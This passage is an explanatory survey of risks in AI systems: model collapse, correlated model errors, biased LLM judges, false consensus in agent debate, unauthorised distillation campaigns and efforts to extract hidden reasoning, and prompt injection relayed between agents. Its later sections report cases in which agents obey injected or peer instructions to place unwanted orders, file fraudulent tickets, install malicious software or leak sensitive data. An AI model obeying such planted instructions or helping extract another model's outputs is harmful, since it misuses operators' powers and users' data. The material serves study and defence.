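After ten generations, the error is ten times the first model's if each new batch of data replaces the old data, and 1.55 times if the batches accumulate. Accumulation adds less error because the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the total when it arrives. Its noise therefore moves the fitted weights $1/i$ as much as it would with replacement, and adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error.

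Small language models trained on simple children's stories behaved similarly. Their test loss rose when the researchers replaced the data and stayed level or fell when they accumulated it. The extra data explained only part of the benefit, since purely synthetic datasets of the same growing size still made the models worse, though more slowly. Even with accumulated data, errors in generated images of faces rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared, so a model can evidently lose rare features without a large increase in its average error.

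Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion, also from linear regression. If synthetic data makes up a fixed share $p$ of a growing dataset, the error stops falling at a floor of roughly

$$\zeta \approx p^2\, \mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$ measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the real one. They call this collapse because more data no longer helps, and they warn that 1% of synthetic data can be enough to cause it. But at 1%, the floor is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with synthetic data alone. Whether that matters depends on how bad the synthetic data is. The two mathematical results don't contradict each other, because an error can stay bounded without ever reaching zero.

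Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace much of the dispute to such differences in meaning. They found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, two groups looked at the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other disagreed because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation study, expect no catastrophic rise in average error as long as real data remains in use. They expect models to lose some rare cases, but say nobody knows how many or how quickly.

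The best large-scale evidence covers a single generation, so it can't show what happens after ten. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 language models on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. With large datasets, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch did much worse. Mixtures containing two-thirds textbook-style text gave worse results than web text alone, and mixtures containing one-third gave better results only when the dataset was large enough. Rephrased pages may do less harm because they keep the facts and topics of human writing.

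Work from 2026 is mostly about which conditions lead to collapse. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) confirms Dohmatob and colleagues' error floor for a fixed mixture but finds that training in two stages removes it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) warns that a statistical method can still rank the importance of variables wrongly when data accumulates. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned on accumulated synthetic instructions improved at its strong skills but got worse at its weak ones, which an average score could hide.

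The source of the data also matters when several models train on one another's output. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model collapses if it receives data, directly or through others, from models that have no stable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its teacher relies on stable data. A developer would therefore need to know the teacher's sources to predict whether the model will collapse.

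### Why agreement is weak evidence

A user who doubts one model can ask three and take the majority answer. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If three models are each right 80% of the time and all fail on the same questions, their majority vote is also right only 80% of the time, so the second and third models don't improve accuracy.

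Agreement between two models is much less reliable when their errors are even partly correlated. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors are independent and they pick wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is wrong about 2% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, an agreed answer is wrong about 8% of the time.

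The 60% figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It covers 71 models on a public set of multiple-choice questions, where random errors would give 33%. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

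Some of this overlap may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option can mislead many models, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will appear to make the same error. Errors in the key would also make accurate models look more alike, because such errors account for a larger share of those models' apparent mistakes. For a user who relies on a vote, though, a shared mistake does the same harm whatever its cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

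*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the problem for models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of six leading judges had an average correlation of 0.44. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{6}{1+5\times 0.44} \approx 1.88$$

At that correlation, adding more judges could never provide more evidence than about 2.3 independent votes. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, since their errors had a correlation of 0.42. Pairing a leading judge with an open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07 because the weaker open-weight judge makes different mistakes, although it makes more of them.

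Ignoring even a small correlation can lead to large mistakes in system design. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) models correlation as a probability $\rho$ that all agents are right or wrong together:

$$P = \rho\, p + (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}}$$

Here $p$ is one agent's error rate and $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the error rate of a vote among independent agents. The paper concludes that 11 agents with a 5% error rate could make only 3.4 errors per million even with a correlation of about 0.99. This doesn't follow from the formula, because shared failures alone would cause 500 errors per million at a correlation of $\rho = 0.01$.

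The correlation between models' errors varies widely with the task and how researchers measure it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. Some of this correlation is probably unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster who sensibly gave it a low probability is wrong. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, but an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. An operator who wants to rely on a vote among models therefore has to measure the correlation on the actual task.

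### Models that judge their own answers

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Self-preference is a grading model's tendency to favour its own answers over those of other models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this is hard to measure, because a model may rate its own answer highly when that answer is better.

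*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this by comparing how a judge ranks its own answer to a medical question with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outsiders did. The answers were anonymous, and revealing the names reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding names is almost useless as a safeguard. Removing the scoring guidelines did not reduce the bias. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, by about the same amount.

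Shared errors can produce this pattern even if the judge doesn't favor its own text as such. A model that gets a dose wrong when it answers will probably accept the same wrong dose when it grades. Kim and colleagues showed the effect by using each judge's own answers as the answer key, a method that would give the judge itself a perfect score. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong. Familiarity is another possible cause. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to how predictable the text is to the judge.

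Choosing a judge from another model family avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but doesn't remove the errors that models share across families. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against known correct answers, separately for every model it grades.

### False statements in agent discussions

When agents work together, one can build on another's mistake, so an ordinary error can spread in the same way as a false message planted by an attacker. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) splits agents' answers into single claims and follows them along a chain of agents, because a score for the final answer can't show where an error began. Later agents may correct or soften a false claim, but they may also repeat or strengthen it.

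*From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines false consensus as adoption of a false statement across the group staying above a chosen threshold for several rounds. Repetition helps a group get there. If four agents repeat what a fifth told them, a newcomer sees five agents in agreement but has evidence from only one. Shared memory makes the error last longer. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents store unverified claims and later reuse them as facts.

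How readily agents accept a false statement varies widely. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared this with how readily they accept an ordinary answer from a peer. In one set of debates on multi-step questions, Llama 3.3 agents adopted a plainly stated false fact in 60% of cases and an ordinary peer answer in 7%. In another set, the rates were 32% and 39%, while agents running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B adopted false facts in 10% of cases and peer answers in 35%. Each set had only 72 to 104 debates, so the estimates are rough. Still, they suggest that the severity of the danger depends on the model and the kind of false statement.

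Debate is supposed to correct such errors. Agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, usually over several rounds. *Debate or Vote* (2025) argues that most of the benefit comes from the majority vote at the end. In its mathematical model, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value in the next round equals its present value.

An urn shows why. Suppose an agent's belief is an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one. A peer with the same belief names the right answer with probability 0.6, and the agent adds a ball for whatever the peer names. The expected share of right balls is then

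$$0.6\times\frac{7}{11} + 0.4\times\frac{6}{11} = 0.6$$

The average hasn't changed, but in any one debate the share has moved to 64% or 55%, and the next peer's answer is likely to push it further the same way. A few chance statements at the start can therefore leave a group firmly convinced of a wrong answer. Adding agents or rounds doesn't change the average in this model. In the experiments in *Debate or Vote*, belief in the right answer stayed essentially flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

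The result depends on right and wrong answers being equally persuasive. If the agent adds two balls for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, perhaps because peers express more confidence when they are right, the expected share rises to about 62%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate improves accuracy on average when confidence correlates with correctness. It also recommends varied starting answers, which make it more likely that an agent proposes the right one. The same weighting would make the group worse if agents were most confident when they were wrong.

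*When Debate Helps* (2026) found mixed results in small models from the same company. Debate among Qwen2.5 agents with 3 billion parameters did little better than a vote, while Qwen3 agents with 4 billion kept improving over the rounds. Even where debate beat voting, it ended in a wrong answer on some questions for which at least one agent had proposed the right one.

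## Copying a model through its answers

Copying a model through its answers puts the sender at risk, whereas in the transfers described so far the risk fell mainly on the receiver. A company that sells access to a model has to send out the model's answers, and a competitor can save them and use them to train its own model.

Unauthorised distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs without permission from the teacher's provider. Licensed distillation is the same technique used with permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of AI companies that distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Stealing a model's weights usually requires a break-in or an insider, and gives the thief the model itself. Parameter extraction, like distillation, uses a model's answers, but it calculates the model's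 weights from them instead of imitating its behaviour.

### From solving equations to imitating skills

Early attacks aimed at exact copies. Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked online services that returned a probability with each prediction. A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, has weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and its probability $p$ for an input $x$ satisfies

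$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b$$

Each query therefore gives one linear equation. A model with $d$ input features has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ suitable queries are enough to recover the whole model. With one feature, for example, an answer of 0.5 at $x=0$ means that $b$ is 0, and an answer of 0.88 at $x=1$ then means that $w$ is about 2.

Nobody has published a comparable shortcut for all the weights of a large language model, but Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer. This layer multiplies the internal state $h$ by a matrix $W$, whose rows are the token vectors described earlier, to give the logits $z = Wh$. Since $h$ has only $d$ numbers, far fewer than there are tokens, all the logit vectors lie in a $d$-dimensional space. Someone who collects more than $d$ of them can find $d$ by counting the independent directions,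 and can work out $W$ up to an unknown change of coordinates. Recovering the layer cost under 20 US dollars for two small OpenAI models.

People who copy models today want skills such as programming, which they can't get by recovering one layer. They can instead train their own base model on text the original model generates, which any customer can collect. Model outputs are also more useful for training than they were in 2016, when services returned a label and a confidence score. Current models return working code, long sequences of tool calls and judgements of other models' answers.

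### The accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the companies allegedly bought it from resellers.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
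| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically censored topics | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use and orchestration | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators, timing that matched its public product plans |

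DeepSeek made the fewest requests, but some of them asked Claude to grade answers against set criteria. These grades supplied scores for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

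OpenAI had made similar claims about DeepSeek eleven days earlier, in a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees use third-party routers to hide where requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI believed the outputs were for the next generation of DeepSeek's R1. The News adds that DeepSeek and its parent company didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

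### Governments and further accusations

On 23 April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal departments a memorandum, NSTM-4. It describes industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, to copy AI models using coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). The Next Web reports that the memorandum commits the government to sharing intelligence with AI companies and exploring ways to hold the copiers accountable. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that this needs specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the copiers' access to advanced chips.

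Congress was considering stronger measures. A House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the day before. The bill would require official assessments of such campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

The reported volumes then became much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity up to August. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) relays the report's figures for seven Chinese companies. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same period to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

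Moonshot also allegedly forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed them Claude's answers without telling them. This would have given Moonshot realistic questions paired with a stronger model's answers.

In the same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

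Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. At a meeting with US officials in July, they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times. By September, China was threatening countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

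### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also campaigns for limits on chip exports to China and used its February findings to argue for them. The findings could still be true, but outsiders can't check them without the account records and request metadata. OpenAI's similar reports make it less likely that Anthropic misread its traffic, though OpenAI has similar interests.

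The US agencies have other sources of information, but the timeline in their advisory can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year. The list may mix up several campaigns or versions of DeepSeek's models.

The Reuters investigation is more independent. Reporters reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that researchers openly described how they used the output of American models. One team, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. The documents show that the practice is common, but they can't confirm the fake accounts or the totals that Anthropic reported.

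Some later claims have much less evidence behind them. In October *The Information* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, to train their newest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that the report relies on anonymous sources and that nobody has published logs or training data. Similar answers from two models wouldn't prove copying, because models from unrelated companies share many errors, as the previous section described, and two developers may have trained on the same public text.

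### How much does a copier gain?

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a copier learns. An exchange might be a one-line answer, a page of reasoning or one step in an agent's long programming job. Many may be duplicates or failures that the copier throws away. But a small, well-chosen set can be valuable, which is why the Shanghai team used 5,000 answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into its smaller models. The 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's first report are too few for a programme of that size but could improve a particular skill.

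The copier also needs a capable base model and the computing power to train it. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it has. The US agencies object that DeepSeek's published training cost of 5.6 million dollars leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. They're right that the figure isn't the full cost of the model, but this doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from the distilled data.

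Sources disagree about the size of the overall effect. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Training the same model with and without the copied data would settle the question, but only the copier can do that with its own model.

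### Where ordinary use ends

According to the Reuters investigation, distillation isn't illegal. IBTimes UK describes the allegations mainly as potential breaches of service agreements that haven't been established in court. With some exceptions, OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. Fake accounts and hidden locations make a case more serious because they suggest that the copier knew the provider would object. Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation, as quoted by Infobae, covers only covert campaigns on an industrial scale.

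Many cases are less clear. A company may use Claude to write code for its own AI product, or a university may publish a set of GPT answers that a competitor later downloads. The US agencies list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI had released that model's weights under a licence that allows very broad use. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

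### Do copies lose the original's safeguards?

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. According to ASIS International, NSTM-4 makes the stronger claim that distillation lets copiers deliberately strip out security protocols. Safeguards could also be lost through neglect, so showing that a copier removed them deliberately requires evidence of intent.

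Some safeguards can't pass to a copy because they operate outside the model. For example, providers run classifiers that check requests and answers, and they ban accounts for misuse. Anyone who copies the model and wants the same protection has to build it themselves.

A student can learn to refuse what the original model refuses, but, as with rare triggers, only if the training data leads it to. Answers to a million ordinary programming tasks contain few refusals, so a student trained on them learns to program without learning what to refuse. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, warns that a student could pick up skills useful for cyberattacks from harmless answers about coding and defence. Even if the data contains refusals, whoever is copying the model has a commercial reason to delete them as failed answers.

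Experiments support this conditional view. In Luo and colleagues' safety training, described earlier, students gave far fewer harmful answers when no trigger was present, because the teacher had scored their answers to harmful requests. So refusals transfer when the training prompts include harmful requests. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless instructions can unintentionally weaken its existing refusals. Some of a copy's loss of refusals may therefore come from further training in general, not from copying.

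Tests of finished models can't separate these causes. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. This is good evidence that its safeguards were weak, but DeepSeek may have done little safety training, in which case the model would have been just as unsafe with data from any source. A better test would start several students from one base model, vary the copied data and measure refusals as well as skill. OpenAI's November study did start its students from the same pretrained model, but it measured their performance on cyber tasks.

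The copier's own choices probably matter most in determining what a copied model refuses. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its models to steer away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek used distillation to add restrictions of its own. Any refusals carried over from the original model would offer limited protection if the copy's weights were published, since users could remove them by fine-tuning. Copying is therefore a safety concern mainly because it spreads powerful abilities sooner, to developers who may not safeguard them. An equally capable model built without copying would raise the same concern.

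### Detecting copiers by their usage

A single request seldom reveals that someone is copying a model. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt asks for an expert data analyst's insights with complete reasoning, which any business might want. The warning sign is hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on one prompt. Providers also have to judge accounts together because each one can send a modest number of requests. The February campaigns averaged only about 700 exchanges per account.

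Copiers respond by hiding their requests in other traffic. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. A copier can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model, so the provider sees only ordinary customers. Martindale describes this as much harder to stop than direct attacks.

False positives are a serious problem in detecting copiers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and a detector flags 95% of those accounts and 1% of the rest. Only about 9% of the flagged accounts would belong to copiers, so a provider that banned them all would ban about ten honest customers for every copier. Anthropic has tightened verification in programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, because copiers often abused them.

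Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The company calls this early evidence, and no provider can count harvesting it fails to detect. The range is also wide, since a 90% cut leaves ten times as much as a 99% cut. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90%, about 15 million would remain, close to the total for all three companies in February. Some of the copying may only have moved to other providers. Sources cited by IBTimes UK said Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI.

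### Hiding the reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can contain steps that the final answer omits, which makes it good training material, so providers often show users only a summary. OpenAI sends the full reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request so that OpenAI does not have to store it.

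On two days in July 2026, over 4,000 users made 16,000 requests to get OpenAI's models to reveal this hidden reasoning, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but didn't know whether a single actor was behind all of it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. One of the attackers' methods was to give encrypted reasoning from one conversation to a model in another conversation and ask it to write out the contents. They didn't break the encryption. Independent researchers confirmed the weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by having weaker models transcribe the reasoning of stronger ones. The attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report.

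OpenAI reports that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI ran these tests itself, using automated attackers. A copier with thousands of accounts can make many attempts, so some may still succeed.

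The benefit of hiding reasoning may be smaller than these figures suggest. In its study of cyber skills, OpenAI trained one student on the teacher's exact reasoning and another on what users normally see, which includes answers, summaries and tool use. The student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested, and the other student did better with less, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). So a copier can learn a lot from visible outputs, which a provider has to show its customers.

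When a company hides a model's reasoning to prevent copying, honest customers can't check the full reasoning behind an answer either, and software that edits a conversation's history may disrupt the model's work. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* explains that in GPT-6.2, changing an earlier message makes OpenAI's interface discard the hidden reasoning that followed it.

### Watermarks and altered answers

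A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but it can provide evidence afterwards. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, and the model slightly favours green ones. A student that imitates the text may pick up the same bias. If a share $\gamma$ of tokens would be green by chance, and $G$ of the student's $N$ tokens are green, the test statistic is

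$$z = \frac{G-\gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, a student that writes 52% green tokens has a $z$ of only 0.4 after 100 tokens, which could easily happen by chance. After 10,000 tokens, $z$ is 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests if the tokens were independent. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) reports that training on watermarked text could be detected with high confidence even when that text made up only 5% of the training data.

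A copier can weaken the watermark by paraphrasing the answers with another model, though this costs money and may lose detail. A positive result shows only that watermarked text was in the training data. The developer might have collected it through fake accounts or found it on public websites where customers had posted it. The watermark can also make answers slightly worse if it strongly favours green tokens.

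The US agencies also recommend subtly altering responses to suspected copiers to make the data less useful to them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. For each possible next token, the provider estimates how much training on it would harm a stand-in student model, then makes the more harmful tokens more likely to appear. A stronger adjustment harms the student more but also makes the teacher's answers less accurate. Copiers can respond by checking the quality of the answers, and the agencies say some already use sophisticated tests to detect such countermeasures.

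False alarms matter even more when a provider subtly worsens its answers to suspected copiers instead of banning them. A customer whose account is suspended knows it and can appeal, but one who gets worse answers may never find out. If the answer is a computer program, the customer might use it without knowing it is faulty.

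## When an agent takes a message as an order

A message can change what an agent does within seconds, because the agent may treat it as an instruction. Unlike distillation, which works through training, this leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the agent can spend money or send files, whoever wrote the message may be able to use those powers too.

### Information and instructions in one sequence

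Ordinary software can keep information and instructions apart. When a shop's website looks up a customer's name, a well-written program sends the command and the name to the database separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, even if it contains one. A language model has no separate input for commands, because its whole context window is one sequence of tokens. Training may lead it to ignore commands in web pages nearly every time, but it may still follow one with unusual wording. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, concludes that any agent that processes untrusted text remains potentially vulnerable.

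A perfect separation between instructions and data would also prevent agents from doing some of what users ask. Someone who tells an agent to deal with a client's email wants it to follow some of the instructions in that email. This is normal between agents, since a planning agent's message to a booking agent consists mostly of instructions. The booking agent has to judge which instructions the planning agent may give, and on whose behalf.

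That judgement is harder than judging a web page because the booking agent usually sees only what the planning agent wrote, not the user's own words or the source documents. A summary may have left out the signs that something was wrong.

Inter-agent trust is the extent to which an agent accepts another agent's claims and carries out its requests without checking them independently. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the strength of this trust, its scope (which information and actions it covers) and how quickly someone can withdraw it. A developer can set all three. If nobody does, they depend on the model's training and on anything in the system prompt about the other agents.

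### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program induced to use its legitimate powers by someone who doesn't have those powers. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to the directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user who had no access to the billing file named it as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler didn't keep track of the fact that its permission came from the company and the file name came from the user.

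Language models make this confusion easier because a request can seem to come from someone else after agents reword it. Suppose an office has a reading agent that can open web pages, a planning agent that divides up the work, and an ordering agent that can pay with the company's card. Someone asks for 12 sandwiches from a local caterer. The caterer has added a line to its web page saying that assistants who place group orders should include ten lemon cakes.

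1. The reading agent reports the prices and delivery times, and adds that group orders include ten lemon cakes.
2. The planning agent, which hasn't seen the page, tells the ordering agent to buy 12 sandwiches and ten lemon cakes.
3. The ordering agent confirms that the message came from the planning agent and that the total is within its limit, and pays.

The ordering agent is the confused deputy. The caterer couldn't charge the office's card for cakes nobody wanted, but it could write a line that led the ordering agent to do so. The line expressed what the caterer wanted, but the reading agent reported it as fact, and it reached the ordering agent as an order from the planning agent. Checking the sender's identity didn't help, because the planning agent did send the message. This is relayed prompt injection, in which the injected instruction reaches an agent through another agent's message.

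Unit 42 produced a similar result with Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. In a demonstration application for managing home energy, one agent could open support tickets for problems with solar panels. An ordinary user got the supervising agent to pass a request word for word to the solar agent, which opened a fraudulent ticket for a refund. The researchers found no flaw in Bedrock itself, and its built-in filter for prompt attacks stopped every attack once they switched it on.

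### Requests from a peer agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model will do for another agent what it refuses to do for a user. They gave 18 models from mid-2025 or earlier the ability to run commands on a computer and tried to get them to install malicious software. In one test, the user asked for this directly. In another, the request was hidden in a document that the agent looked up. In a third, the agent that read the document couldn't run commands itself and had to ask a second agent that could.

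Of the 18 models, 17 (94.4%) carried out the direct request, 15 (83.3%) carried out the request in the document, and all 18 carried out the request from a peer. Llama 4 refused the direct request and the one in the document but carried out the peer's. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused only the request in the document. In the document and peer tests, the user still got a correct answer to the original question and had no reason to suspect anything.

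Some accounts of this research give 82% for peer requests instead of 100%. That figure comes from an earlier version of the study, where 14 of 17 models (82.4%) obeyed a peer and seven (41.2%) obeyed a direct request. In the later version, only one more model obeyed a peer than obeyed a user. The newer figures show worse security overall but are weaker evidence that models trust peers more than people.

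Both percentages are shares of models, not attempts. In the later version, a model counted as vulnerable if it installed the software once in up to 18 attempts across six different prompts. A model that installed it only 5% of the time would have a 60% chance of being counted as vulnerable after 18 attempts. Success rates for single prompts show a clearer difference. The most effective prompt delivered through a document worked on 77.8% of models, while the most effective one in the peer test worked on all of them.

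Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the difference to trust between agents. But the peer test changed more than the sender. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, and it received the bare command, without the urgent and manipulative wording that surrounded it in the other tests. That wording may have made some models less likely to comply. To isolate the effect of trust, a user would have to give the second agent the same bare command. If it obeyed the user as well, the result would show that models follow instructions too readily, whoever sends them.

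Other evidence supports that reading. In the direct test, five models recognised that the request was malicious and carried it out anyway. The researchers also tested three models with a tool meant only for checking network connections. The direct and document attacks still worked, because the models passed the attacker's additions on to the tool. The peer attack failed on all three, because the second agent picked out the network address it needed and dropped the rest. The peer attack succeeded again when the tool had options that could run other commands. So a second agent can filter out an attack if its job is narrow enough.

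### Trust as a setting, and trust by inheritance

Xu and colleagues studied a less obvious failure, in which an agent tells another agent more than it needs for its task. In their study, one agent held sensitive information and another asked it for help. For example, a project manager's agent might need the total payroll for a budget. The minimum necessary answer would be one number, and an answer that also listed names and salaries would count as over-exposure. The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the answer goes beyond the minimum.

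Researchers ran 1,488 conversations between agents in 19 invented scenes, from office work to a Mars colony, using four models and three software frameworks. They set the first agent's trust in the second at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Higher trust made the agents more successful at their tasks but also made them reveal more of the sensitive information, though by different amounts in different systems. Splitting up that information and adding a guardian agent to supervise the exchange both reduced the leaks.

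The direction of this result is unsurprising, because the trust setting worked by loosening the rules for refusing and allowing more detailed answers. The experiment therefore can't show that agents come to trust each other on their own. It does show that the same setting controls both usefulness and leakage, so a developer who raises it to make agents cooperate better should also expect more leakage.

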